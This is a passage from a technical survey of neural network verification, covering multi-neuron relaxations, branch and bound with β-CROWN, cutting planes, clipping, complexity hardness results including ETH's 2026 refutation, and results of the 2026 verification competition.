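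One way past the barrier is to add inequalities that involve several neurons. In the example, every allowed input satisfies |z₁| + |z₂| ≤ 2, which implies h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2. Adding this second inequality as a constraint proves the requirement immediately. Multi-neuron relaxations such as k-ReLU derive such constraints by computing the smallest convex region that contains the joint behaviour of up to k unstable neurons. The computation needed grows quickly with k, so verifiers apply it to small groups.

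*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) overcomes the limit without combining neurons. It relaxes h as a function of all the neuron's inputs, instead of only their weighted sum z. Consider max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with both inputs between 0 and 1. The triangle gives ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2, which bounds the maximum by 1.5. But ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is also at most 1 − x₂, because both inputs are at most 1. Adding x₂ to both sides gives the correct bound of 1. The triangle cannot express this inequality because 1 − x₂ is not a function of z alone.

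Rewriting a network cannot always make its triangle bounds exact. Baader and colleagues proved that no finite ReLU network that computes max(x₁, x₂) has exact triangle bounds on every box of inputs. This is surprising because the function's largest value on a box is always at the corner where both inputs are largest. Functions of one input are easier. Every piecewise-linear function that only rises or only falls has a network with exact interval bounds, and every convex piecewise-linear function has a network with exact triangle bounds.

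*Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) proves that joint constraints, however strong, cannot give exact bounds for every network. In one example, the first part of the network outputs u₁ and u₂, and the second part computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|. The first part can produce the pairs (2, 0) and (0, 2) but never (1, 1), and the true minimum of the final output is 1. A convex region that contains (2, 0) and (0, 2) must also contain their midpoint, (1, 1), where the second part gives 0. So even the best possible convex relaxation of each whole layer cannot prove a lower bound above 0.

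Relaxing several layers together does not solve this in general. For any fixed fraction of the network's depth below 100%, Mao and colleagues construct networks on which relaxing that fraction of the layers together still leaves an arbitrarily large error. They insert layers that pass their inputs on unchanged, which pushes the two parts too far apart for any constraint to connect them. They also show that every ReLU network has an equivalent version that the best layer-by-layer relaxation bounds exactly, but constructing it their way requires already knowing the exact bounds, so the method isn't practical. The theorems, which they have formalised in the proof language Lean, mean that a complete verifier needs something besides a convex relaxation, and in practice that is usually splitting.

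### Branch and bound

A common way to split is to pick an unstable neuron and consider z ≥ 0 and z ≤ 0 separately, so that the neuron no longer needs a relaxation in either case. For the example and the requirement that y stay below 2.5, the search is:

| Case | Linear upper bound | Largest value | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs | x₁ + 2 | 3 | Split on neuron 1 |
| Neuron 1 inactive | (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 | 2 | Closed |
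| Neuron 1 active | (3x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 | 3 | Split on neuron 2 |
| Neuron 1 active, neuron 2 active | 2x₁ | 2 | Closed |
| Neuron 1 active, neuron 2 inactive | x₁ + x₂ | 2 | Closed |

As in the mixed-integer search, three closed cases suffice instead of four.

Tighter bounds close cases earlier. Mao and colleagues proved that, in the worst case over the order of splits, branch and bound with the best layer-by-layer relaxation never needs more closed cases than a procedure that relaxes neurons separately. It sometimes needs exponentially fewer. But the total time also depends on the cost of each bound, and cheap bounds on a great many cases have so far worked very well. The verifier α,β-CROWN uses this approach. In outline, it works as follows:

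1. Search for a violation with an attack.
2. Compute bounds for all the allowed inputs with α-CROWN. If they prove the property, stop.
3. Take a large batch of open cases and choose a neuron, or an input, to split in each.
4. Bound all the new cases in parallel on a graphics processor, using the conditions that the splits have added.
5. Discard the cases whose bounds exclude a violation, and return to step 3 until no case is open or time runs out.

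### How β-CROWN uses the split conditions

A split makes one neuron linear and also excludes some of the inputs, but ordinary bound propagation cannot use that exclusion. When both example neurons are active, y = 2x₁. Using only the range −1 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1, the best lower bound is y ≥ −2. But both neurons are active only when x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, which together imply x₁ ≥ 0, so y is never negative in this case.

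A linear programming solver takes such conditions into account but is slow. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, found a way to include them in bound propagation. Each condition gets a multiplier β ≥ 0. Since z₁ and z₂ are not negative in this case, subtracting multiples of them can only lower the expression, and so:

y ≥ 2x₁ − β₁(x₁ + x₂) − β₂(x₁ − x₂)

With β₁ = β₂ = 0, the bound is −2 as before. With both at ½, it rises to −1. With both at 1, everything on the right cancels and the bound is 0, which is exact. The verifier adjusts the β values and the α slopes together by gradient steps, and every choice with β ≥ 0 gives a correct bound.

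If the conditions of a case contradict each other, no input belongs to it, and increasing the multipliers can raise the lower bound without limit. β-CROWN detects this and discards the case. α-CROWN had no such test, so Xu and colleagues occasionally had to call a linear programming solver to keep their verifier complete. Wang and colleagues proved that branch and bound with β-CROWN is complete without such a solver, because β-CROWN's best bound is exact once the search has split every unstable neuron.

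### Choosing neurons and running cases in parallel

The order of splits can greatly affect the size of the search. A common rule, BaBSR, scores each unstable neuron by a rough estimate of how much splitting it would improve the bound, then splits the neuron with the highest score. Filtered Smart Branching (FSB) uses those scores to select a few candidates, computes the actual bounds for each, and picks the one with the largest improvement.

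Wang and colleagues compared verifiers on 100 robustness queries for each of three networks that classify small colour photographs, with a limit of one hour per query. The results for two of the networks were:

| Verifier | Time, "Base" | Cases, "Base" | Timeouts, "Base" | Time, "Deep" | Cases, "Deep" | Timeouts, "Deep" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programmes, BaBSR | 2,368 s | 1,021 | 36% | 2,751 s | 401 | 39% |
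| α-CROWN | 695 s | 119,523 | 17% | 106 s | 2,455 | 1% |
| β-CROWN, BaBSR | 226 s | 509,609 | 6% | 6.1 s | 205 | 0% |
| β-CROWN, FSB | 118 s | 208,018 | 3% | 5.7 s | 41 | 0% |

Times and numbers of cases are averages per query. On the "Base" network, the verifier that used linear programmes took about 2.3 seconds per case, and β-CROWN with FSB took less than a thousandth of a second. The figures for the first two verifiers come from earlier publications, so part of the difference is due to hardware. But much of it comes from the method. Bound propagation consists mostly of matrix multiplications, which a graphics processor can do for many cases at once, while linear programming solvers are hard to run this way.

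Wang and colleagues also tested whether fast splitting beats tighter relaxations. On 1,000 test images for a small convolutional digit classifier, plain CROWN certified 15.8%. PRIMA, a verifier that uses joint constraints on groups of neurons, certified 59.8% in an average of 42 seconds. β-CROWN with FSB certified 72.7% in 7 seconds, and attacks showed that no verifier could certify more than 73.2%. On another digit classifier, semidefinite programming, a relaxation that also links neurons but takes more computation, certified 43.4% of images and took more than 20 hours for each, while β-CROWN certified 70.5% in an average of 21 seconds.

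### Cutting planes and learned conflicts

Joint constraints are still useful inside the search. A cutting plane, such as h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2 in the example, is a linear inequality that every real behaviour of the network satisfies but some points of the relaxation violate. Ladner and colleagues list two methods by which α,β-CROWN adds cutting planes to bound propagation. The first, GCP-CROWN, gives each inequality its own multiplier, as β-CROWN does for split conditions, and can take its inequalities from a mixed-integer solver.

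The second method, BICCOS, derives inequalities from cases that the search has already closed. Suppose the verifier closes the case in which neurons 3 and 8 are active and neuron 5 is inactive. Any violation must then differ from this combination in at least one place. If a is 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one, as in the mixed-integer encoding, this means:

a₃ + a₈ + (1 − a₅) ≤ 2

An inequality learned from a closed case becomes useful when the verifier can leave out splits that the proof didn't need, because the shorter inequality also applies in other parts of the search. An inequality that listed every split leading to the closed case would be of little use, since the search never returns to exactly that combination.

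Like other DPLL(T) solvers, NeuralSAT stores the same kind of information in the form of logical rules. If neurons 3 and 8 are active in a later case, the rule against the combination above makes neuron 5 active without a split. Such a rule settles a neuron only when all the other states in it are fixed, whereas a cutting plane can tighten the bounds while several of them are still open, but logical rules take very little computation to apply. NeuralSAT's theory solver works with abstractions of the network, such as the bounds described above, instead of relying on simplex alone.

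*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) reports how much the cutting planes add. For a digit classifier trained on attacks, β-CROWN certified 71.0% of the images, GCP-CROWN 71.5% and BICCOS 76.0%, close to the upper bound of 76.5% set by attacks. For one classifier of colour photographs, the figures were 42.0%, 47.5% and 48.0%, with an upper bound of 53.0%. The average time per certified image rose from 4 seconds to between 9 and 10.5, partly because the stronger methods certified harder images.

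### When to split the inputs instead

A verifier can also split the range of an input. In the example, halving the range of x₁ gives a bound of 4/3 for x₁ between −1 and 0 and a bound of 8/3 for the other half. The first bound is below 2.5, so that half needs no further splitting. Halving the other half again gives bounds of 1.8 and 2.4, which are both below 2.5. This search also ends with three cases, although no split has fixed the state of a neuron. Narrowing an input's range tightens l and u for every neuron that depends on that input.

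Splitting the input ranges works best when a network has few inputs and a specification covers a large part of their range. The ACAS Xu networks have only five inputs, so halving every input range once gives 32 boxes. An image with 3,072 colour values would give 2³⁰⁷² boxes, and halving the range of one value barely changes the weighted sums. Splitting neurons is usually better for networks with this many inputs. PyRAT splits inputs for smaller problems and neurons for larger ReLU networks, while CORA splits both at the same time.

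ReLU is linear on each side of zero, but splitting a smooth activation does not generally make it linear. GenBaB, an extension of α,β-CROWN for smooth activations, can split a neuron at another value s and consider z ≤ s and z ≥ s separately. Each part of the curve is then easier to enclose between two lines, but it is still curved, so further splits may be necessary.

### Clip-and-Verify

A large search usually keeps the hidden-layer bounds from its first pass, because recomputing them for every case would take too long. As the search goes on, the cases cover smaller sets of inputs, but their l and u are still the bounds for the original set. Zhou and colleagues developed two ways to update them with little computation, and α,β-CROWN has used both since 2025.

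Relaxed clipping removes inputs for which a bound already proves the requirement. The first bound in the example, y ≤ x₁ + 2, is too weak to prove y < 2.5 on the whole square, but it is enough wherever x₁ is below 0.5. Only inputs with x₁ between 0.5 and 1 remain. For those, z₁ and z₂ lie between −0.5 and 2, and the new upper lines give y ≤ 1.6x₁ + 0.8, which is at most 2.4. This proves the requirement for the whole square without splitting.

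The verifier starts with a linear inequality that all the remaining inputs must satisfy. To find the new limit for one input variable, it sets every other variable to the value that makes the inequality easiest to satisfy, then solves for that variable. The inequality can come from the output bound, as here, or from a split condition. When the search splits input ranges, it clips both halves after the split, using the inequality from the parent case. This usually removes more than clipping the parent would. In one network described by Zhou and colleagues, recomputing all the bounds takes 10 seconds per case, while updating them for a smaller box takes 0.3 seconds.

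Some inequalities exclude many inputs without making the box smaller. The condition that neuron 1 is active, x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, removes half the square, but the corners (−1, 1) and (1, −1) remain, so x₁ and x₂ both keep their full range. Complete clipping applies the inequality directly to each neuron's bounds. Suppose the lower bound on some neuron is the smallest value of 2x₁ + x₂. The condition raises this bound from −3 to −1, because 2x₁ + x₂ = x₁ + (x₁ + x₂) ≥ x₁ ≥ −1.

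To find such bounds automatically, the verifier again introduces a multiplier for the inequality. With one inequality, the best multiplier is always one of a short list of values that the verifier can calculate and sort, so it needs no general solver. With several inequalities, it adjusts one multiplier at a time. In one test, this took 0.0028 seconds per round, compared with 2.47 seconds for Gurobi, even with Gurobi limited to ten iterations. The two methods' bounds were about equally accurate.

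Zhou and colleagues tested clipping on three sets of queries that are best handled by splitting inputs: lsnc (stability of neural controllers), ACAS Xu, and nn4sys (networks for tasks inside computer systems).

| Queries | No clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc | 142.3 million cases, 115 s | 66.4 million, 98 s | 5.3 million, 84 s |
| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million cases, 281 s | 2.6 million, 150 s | 1.5 million, 169 s |
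| nn4sys | 4.4 million cases, 1,581 s | 2.3 million, 1,166 s | 2.1 million, 2,846 s |

Complete clipping reduced the number of cases by 96%, 79% and 52% on the three sets. It was slower than relaxed clipping on two of them because it does more work per case, and on nn4sys it was slower than no clipping. The running times without clipping appear to come from the 2024 competition, so comparing the numbers of cases is safer. Across the three sets, clipping verified only one additional property, for an ACAS Xu network.

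Clipping made a greater difference on harder control problems. One task was to prove that a neural controller keeps a simulated quadrotor stable over a large range of starting states. Without clipping, α,β-CROWN had not finished after three days. Relaxed clipping took about 58 hours and complete clipping about 22. On a version with a larger range, only complete clipping succeeded, after 29 hours and about 1.5 billion cases.

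The gains were smaller for image classifiers, where the search splits neurons. Adding clipping to BICCOS raised the number of verified queries from 121 to 131 on a set with 100 image classes, and from 138 to 144 on a set with 200. Attacks ruled out all but 168 queries in the first set and 157 in the second, so 37 and 13 remained undecided. For a small vision transformer with about 76,000 parameters, clipping raised the certified share from 59% to 61%, but it halved the average time and cut the number of cases by nearly 45%.

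## Why exact checking is hard in the worst case

Good bounds and splitting rules can remove most of the cases in a search, but all known complete verifiers still take exponential time on some queries. Complexity theory gives strong evidence that this will also be true of any future complete verifier.

The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. NP contains the yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has short evidence that a program can check in polynomial time. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time, so a polynomial-time algorithm for one NP-complete problem would lead to one for every problem in NP. Most theorists expect that no such algorithm exists, but the question, known as P versus NP, was still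 open in December 2026, when the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow discussed it in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026).

For ReLU networks and specifications made of linear conditions, deciding whether a violating input exists is NP-complete. The proof shows that the problem belongs to NP and that a fast verifier would also give a fast way to solve a problem already known to be NP-complete.

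### Short evidence for a violation

A proof that the problem is in NP could use a violating input as evidence, but inputs consist of real numbers, so the proof would have to show that some violating input has few enough digits to write down. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found flaws in the earlier proofs and gave a different argument that takes its evidence from the ReLUs instead of the input values.

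The evidence is one bit per ReLU, recording whether the neuron is active or inactive. Given these states, a linear programme can determine in polynomial time whether any input satisfies the remaining constraints. For the small example network and the query "can y reach 1.5?", the evidence could be "neuron 1 active, neuron 2 inactive". For an ACAS Xu network, it would be 300 bits. Each list of states is quick to check, but finding the right one among 2³⁰⁰ possibilities is hard.

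### A network that counts satisfied clauses

The second half starts from 3-SAT, the standard NP-complete problem. A 3-CNF formula joins clauses with "and", and each clause joins three literals with "or", where a literal is a variable or its negation. The question is whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true. Here is a formula with three variables and two clauses:

(a or b or c) and (not a or not b or c)

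Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, turns any such formula into a ReLU network that counts the clauses an assignment satisfies. The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and works in three stages:

1. Two ReLUs compute each literal. For a variable with input z, the literal "a" has the value 2·ReLU(z − ½) − 2·ReLU(z − 1), which is 0 up to z = ½ and rises to 1 at z = 1. The literal "not a" has the value 2·ReLU(½ − z) − 2·ReLU(−z), which is 1 at z = 0 and falls to 0 at z = ½.
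2. Two more ReLUs handle each clause. They take the sum s of its three literals and compute ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1), so a clause with two or three true literals still counts only once.
3. The output node adds the clause values.

With n variables and m clauses, this takes 4n + 2m + 1 nodes besides the inputs, or 17 for the formula above. Some of its values are:

| Input (a, b, c) | Sum for clause 1 | Sum for clause 2 | Output | Clauses satisfied after rounding the input |
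|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| (0.9, 0.2, 0.5) | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 2 |
| (½, ½, ½) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last two rows matter because a verifier must consider every real input, and a fractional input might score higher than any true-or-false assignment. Wurm rules this out by rounding each input to 1 if it is above ½ and to 0 otherwise. If a clause is false after rounding, all three of its literals had the value 0 before rounding, so the clause adds nothing to the output. Every other clause adds at most 1, so the output never exceeds the number of clauses the rounded assignment satisfies.

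So the query "can the output reach m?" is SAT exactly when the formula is satisfiable. A formula with 1,000 variables and 4,000 clauses becomes a network of 12,001 nodes, and building it takes time proportional to the length of the formula. A verifier that always finished in polynomial time would therefore solve 3-SAT in polynomial time, and P would equal NP.

Even approximating the maximum is hard. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the maximum is at most m − 1, so knowing it to within 0.4 would settle whether the formula is satisfiable. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) prove in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that approximating a network's maximum within any constant factor is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time bound-propagation method can guarantee bounds within a factor of ten,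 or even a thousand, of the true maximum on every network.

Sälzer and Lange show that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with just one layer and simple specifications, and also for networks whose weights meet only minimal requirements.

### Proving a property

The opposite problem, proving that no violating input exists, is complete for co-NP, the class of problems in which every "no" answer has short evidence. Wurm shows that checking monotonicity is also co-NP-complete. Wurm places the search for a hidden trigger one level higher, and verification with uncertain weights in a different and probably harder class.

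If NP and co-NP differ, as most theorists believe, some true properties of ReLU networks have no short proof in any format that a program can check in polynomial time. A better search strategy would not help with those properties, because the verifier would still have to write out a long proof. This is another reason UNSAT answers are harder to check than SAT answers.

### What the worst case leaves open

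NP-completeness concerns the hardest queries of each size. The networks in the proof are constructed to encode logical formulas rather than trained. A trained network may be far easier to verify, as in the ACAS Xu study, where Reluplex had to examine only a tiny fraction of the possible cases. The theorem also gives no size at which verification stops being practical. Fortnow similarly notes that P ≠ NP could be true even if solvers work well on the Boolean formulas people care about.

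A theorem that hard networks are rare would be more reassuring. The clause-counting network depends on exact values such as ½ and 1, so one might hope that a little noise in the weights would remove whatever makes it hard. Smoothed analysis studies this kind of question by letting an adversary choose the worst instance, adding a little random noise to every number in it, and averaging the running time over the noise. It explains why the simplex method is fast in practice, even though the method takes exponential time on some specially built linear programmes.

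The same explanation fails for exact verification. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) adds independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, about 0.0005, to every weight and constant. It proves that no sound and complete verifier has a polynomial average running time on every network perturbed this way, unless BPP contains NP. BPP is the class of problems that a randomised algorithm can solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error, and few theorists expect it to contain NP.

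Wurm's network would not be enough to prove this. Its two possible answers differ by 1 however many clauses there are, while the combined effect of the noise grows with the number of weights. Soltanalian needs a gap that grows as well, and gets it in four steps:

1. A known theorem supplies a harder starting point. It is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from formulas in which every assignment leaves at least a tenth of the clauses false.
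2. A network with one hidden layer and four ReLUs per clause has the maximum (m − u)/3, where u is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment leaves false. The maximum is m/3 for a satisfiable formula and at most 0.3m for the other kind.
3. The query asks whether the output can exceed a threshold halfway between these values, which leaves a margin of about 0.017m on either side. The noise moves the output by at most about 0.009m on average.
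4. The margin and the noise both grow in proportion to m, so large deviations become very unlikely. The probability that the noise changes the correct answer is at most e to the power −m/8, which is already below 0.04% for 64 clauses.

A verifier that was fast on the noisy networks would therefore solve the original problem with only a small chance of error.

The theorem shows that verification can be hard even when the weights do not line up perfectly. But the adversary still chooses the starting network, so the result is not evidence that typical trained networks are hard to verify, and Soltanalian does not claim that it is. Noise might also help a particular verifier on particular networks. The proof covers only small noise, because at about twice the stated level the average shift would use up the whole margin.

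Real computers round numbers, which also affects the difficulty of verification. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer studied networks that use fixed-point or floating-point numbers of finite width, with specifications written as conditions on strings of bits. Wurm reports that they proved this version PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains every problem that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, in any amount of time, so it includes both NP and co-NP and is probably larger than either. Rounding alone can't explain the added difficulty, because with 32-bit numbers and conditions that are quick to evaluate, the bits of a violating input are short evidence that anyone can check by running the network. The added difficulty must come from the specifications or from how the problem states the width of the numbers.

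### Networks with few inputs

The clause-counting network needs one input per variable, so it leaves open whether networks with only a few inputs are easier to check. They are easier in one respect, because fewer combinations of neuron states can occur. In the example network, the lines x₁ + x₂ = 0 and x₁ − x₂ = 0 cut the square of inputs into four regions, one for each combination of neuron states. In general, n lines cut a plane into at most 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 regions. A single layer of 100 neurons with two inputs produces at most 5,051 regions, so nearly all of its roughly 10³⁰ combinations of neuron states never occur.

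A network with d inputs and H hidden layers of at most n neurons each has at most a constant times nᴴᵈ regions, and it is linear in each one. A verifier can therefore list the regions and solve a linear programme for each. This takes polynomial time if d and H are fixed, but the exponent makes the method impractical even for small networks. The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons, so nᴴᵈ is 50³⁰, or about 10⁵¹.

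Depth is in the exponent because adding layers can multiply the number of straight pieces in the function a network computes. The function 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1, so it has two straight pieces. Each further application of the function to its own output doubles that number, so 20 applications use 40 ReLUs and produce more than a million pieces from a single input. Froese and colleagues prove that when depth is unrestricted, finding an input with a positive output is NP-hard even for networks with one input.

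For a fixed depth, the remaining question is whether d has to be in the exponent. An algorithm whose running time was some function of d multiplied by, say, the cube of the network's size could be practical for low-dimensional controllers. Froese and colleagues show that such an algorithm is unlikely to exist, even for networks with a single hidden layer. They start from the problem of finding, in a graph whose vertices have k colours, one vertex of each colour such that all k are connected to each other. They translate this into a verification problem for a network whose number of inputs, d, is proportional to k. Moving d out of the exponent for verification would therefore move k out of the exponent for the graph problem, which would contradict the standard assumption of parameterised complexity, the branch of complexity theory that separates such quantities from the overall input size.

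Assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, they also derived the sharper result that the exponent must grow in proportion to d, so listing all the regions is essentially optimal.

### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Impagliazzo and Paturi's Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), proposed in 1999, holds that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2ᶜⁿ on formulas with n variables. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted it with the help of AI. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a deterministic algorithm, discovered by an internal Claude model, that also counts the satisfying assignments. A formal proof in Lean accompanies it. The running time is 2ᴱ, where E grows like n · log log n / √(log n). E/n tends to zero, so E eventually falls below cn for every c > 0, but extremely slowly.

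NP-completeness never depended on ETH, and the new running time is far from polynomial. The hardness of verification and Soltanalian's theorem both stand. The sharper result about input dimension has lost its support, along with many other lower bounds that assumed ETH. As Fortnow stresses in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the failure of ETH does not make its consequences false. Listing the regions may still be close to optimal, but the published argument no longer supports this.

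Other assumptions can restore part of the lost bound. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (Molter, 2026) examines which bounds follow from the standard assumption of parameterised complexity. That assumption keeps d in the exponent but does not rule out an exponent that grows like √d. Molter also describes a hypothesis by Stefan Szeider about finding k mutually connected vertices in a k × k grid, one from each row. It implies that the running-time exponent for finding k mutually connected vertices in an ordinary graph must grow in proportion to k. Because the translation by Froese and colleagues keeps the number of inputs proportional to k, Szeider's hypothesis would restore their bound for networks with one hidden layer.

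For the dependence on network size, *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990. This hypothesis rules out only algorithms whose exponent grows like the formula's length raised to a power below 1, such as 0.99. The new algorithms are not that fast. Wurm's network has a size proportional to n + m, so if the hypothesis holds, no verifier can handle every network of N ReLUs in time 2ᴱ with E growing like N to the power 0.99. This bound is only slightly weaker than the one ETH would have given.

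A faster algorithm for 3-SAT does not by itself produce a faster verifier. The hardness proof translates formulas into networks, but using the new algorithm would require translating networks into formulas, and encoding the arithmetic takes many variables. For a layer of 50 neurons with 50 inputs each that calculates in 16-bit numbers, a formula that stores every partial sum needs at least 50 × 50 × 16 = 40,000 variables, although the layer has only 50 either-or choices. Fortnow notes that, for the same reason, the algorithm gives no improvement for Subset Sum or the Travelling Salesman problem. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) describes graph problems where even a logarithmic factor cancels the gain, because their natural encoding turns n vertices into about n log n variables.

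Even for 3-SAT, the improvement begins only with formulas far too large for any computer to store. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that no algorithm of this type gains anything on general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, the method that practical Boolean solvers use.

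## How large a network current verifiers can handle

The hardness theorems set no practical size limit, so evidence about size has to come from running verifiers on actual queries. The broadest test is the annual competition. In July 2026, thirteen tools from eleven teams competed on 3,618 queries about 553 networks. The results show no single maximum size. Verifiers settled every query about a network with 138 million parameters (weights and constants), but for two networks with fewer than 80,000 parameters, the winner left more than a third of the queries unsettled.

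### The 2026 competition

The people who propose a benchmark (a set of related queries) also choose its time limits. In 2026 the limit was 20 seconds per query for small sentence classifiers, 100 seconds for several sets of image classifiers and 116 seconds for ACAS Xu. Each team picked one of three Amazon cloud machines that cost the same to rent. Ten tools ran on a machine with 32 virtual processors and a graphics processor with 24 GB of memory, and the other three ran on one with 64 virtual processors and no graphics processor. An open query is therefore one left unsolved after a few minutes on a mid-range machine, and some of these queries might be solved in a run of several days.

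After adding up the points for correct answers and the penalties for wrong ones, the organisers rescale each benchmark so that the best tool scores 100. The main track had 24 benchmarks and 3,373 queries, so the highest possible total was 2,400. Rescaling matters because the sentence classifiers alone supplied 1,080 of the queries. Ladner and colleagues report these results for the main track:

| Place | Tool | Score | Queries settled | Of these, proofs | Place in 2025 |
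|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344 | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1 |
| 2 | vibecheck | 2,279 | 3,108 | 1,947 | – |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,814 | 2,679 | 1,586 | 3 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,726 | 2,637 | 1,639 | 2 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,150 | 1,991 | 1,028 | 5 |
| 6 | CORA | 1,056 | 1,776 | 878 | 4 |
| 7 | Bright | 1,001 | 2,048 | 1,026 | – |
| 8 | n2v | 985 | 1,677 | 632 | – |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665 | 1,551 | 544 | – |
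| 10 | ACT | 650 | 1,558 | 799 | – |
| 11 | nnenum | 489 | 1,378 | 683 | 6 |
| 12 | SobolBox | 451 | 559 | 204 | 7 |
| 13 | Agate | 0 | 254 | 254 | – |

α,β-CROWN settled 94% of the queries, including every query in 13 of the 24 benchmarks. Of the 209 it failed to settle, 190 came from five sets of image classifiers.

The organisers marked 86 of NeuralSAT's answers on the sentence classifiers as incorrect, and the penalties wiped out its score on that benchmark. Without them, NeuralSAT would have finished about one point ahead of PyRAT instead of behind it. Agate scored nothing because a late bug corrupted the violating inputs it reported.

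The 2025 competition used the same scoring and choice of machines, but Kaulen and colleagues list only seven ranked tools and 16 benchmarks in the main track, so the two years' totals are not comparable. Even the swap in rank between NeuralSAT and PyRAT is hard to interpret, because both reports list the same code version for NeuralSAT, while PyRAT gained a graphics processor by moving to a different machine.

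### Why the parameter count misleads

The benchmarks below are ordered by network size. The last three columns show how many queries the winner, the third-placed tool and the simplest tool each settled.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Queries | α,β-CROWN | PyRAT | SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a quadrotor controller | 275 | 6 | 80 | 80 | 8 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 186 | 186 | 92 |
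| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 70 | 0 |
| Malware classifiers | 102,000–1.5 million | about 4,000 | 150 | 150 | 146 | 149 |
| Image classifiers, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 160 | 119 | 33 |
| Image classifier, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 177 | 110 | 35 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 32 | 32 | 32 | 0 |
| Image generators | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 21 | 20 | 19 | 0 |
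| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 15 | 0 |

VGG-16 is the largest network in the competition, but some of its queries allow only one pixel to change, while others allow the whole image to change. α,β-CROWN proved 15 of the 18 queries in 9 to 26 seconds each and the other three in about 18 minutes each. PyRAT and NeuralSAT proved only the same 15. The three slow queries are probably the ones that allow the most pixels to change.

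A change to one pixel is much easier to verify because it affects few neurons in the first layer. In VGG-16, that layer applies 64 filters, each covering 3 × 3 pixels, at every position of a 224 × 224 image, which gives about 3.2 million neurons. Changing one pixel affects nine positions, or 576 neurons, and the verifier can treat the rest as constants. The change spreads in later layers, but it is often too small to make many neurons unstable.

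The number of parameters is also a poor guide to the number of neurons. All positions in a convolutional layer share the same weights, so those 3.2 million neurons have only 1,792 parameters in total. A later, fully connected layer in the same network uses about 103 million parameters for 4,096 neurons.

The two vision transformers have less than a thousandth of the parameters of VGG-16, but in every query all 3,072 colour values can change, each by up to 1/255 of its range. Their attention layers also multiply computed values together and apply softmax in the middle of the network. Such a network stays nonlinear even when the sign of every ReLU input is fixed, so the usual method of splitting a query into cases by those signs is less effective. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 queries within the 100-second limit.

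ACT received credit for proving all 200, including the 77 that α,β-CROWN left open, at about one second each. This result needs independent confirmation because the benchmark excludes nearly all queries with known violations, so a wrong UNSAT answer could go unnoticed, and because the organisers marked ten of ACT's answers on other benchmarks as incorrect.

The quadrotor benchmark uses an even smaller network, listed at 275 parameters, yet only α,β-CROWN and vibecheck proved any of its 68 true properties. The time limit was short, averaging about 27 seconds per query, but the queries also cover large regions of the input space and leave little margin between the true output and the output limit being checked.

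### What makes a query hard

Fewer inputs usually make a query easier, even in a large network. The lattice networks have up to 67 million parameters, many of them zero, and two inputs. α,β-CROWN generally settled these queries in under 8 seconds, since splitting two input ranges quickly produces small regions. SobolBox gave the right answer on all 32 queries, although it only samples the network and does not prove its answers.

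Having many free inputs hinders verification less when each can vary only slightly. The MetaRoom benchmark contains classifiers of indoor scenes with up to 7.4 million parameters and 5,376 inputs. For each query, a verifier must determine whether the classification stays the same under a tiny camera movement, such as a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre. Three tools settled 99 of the 100 queries.

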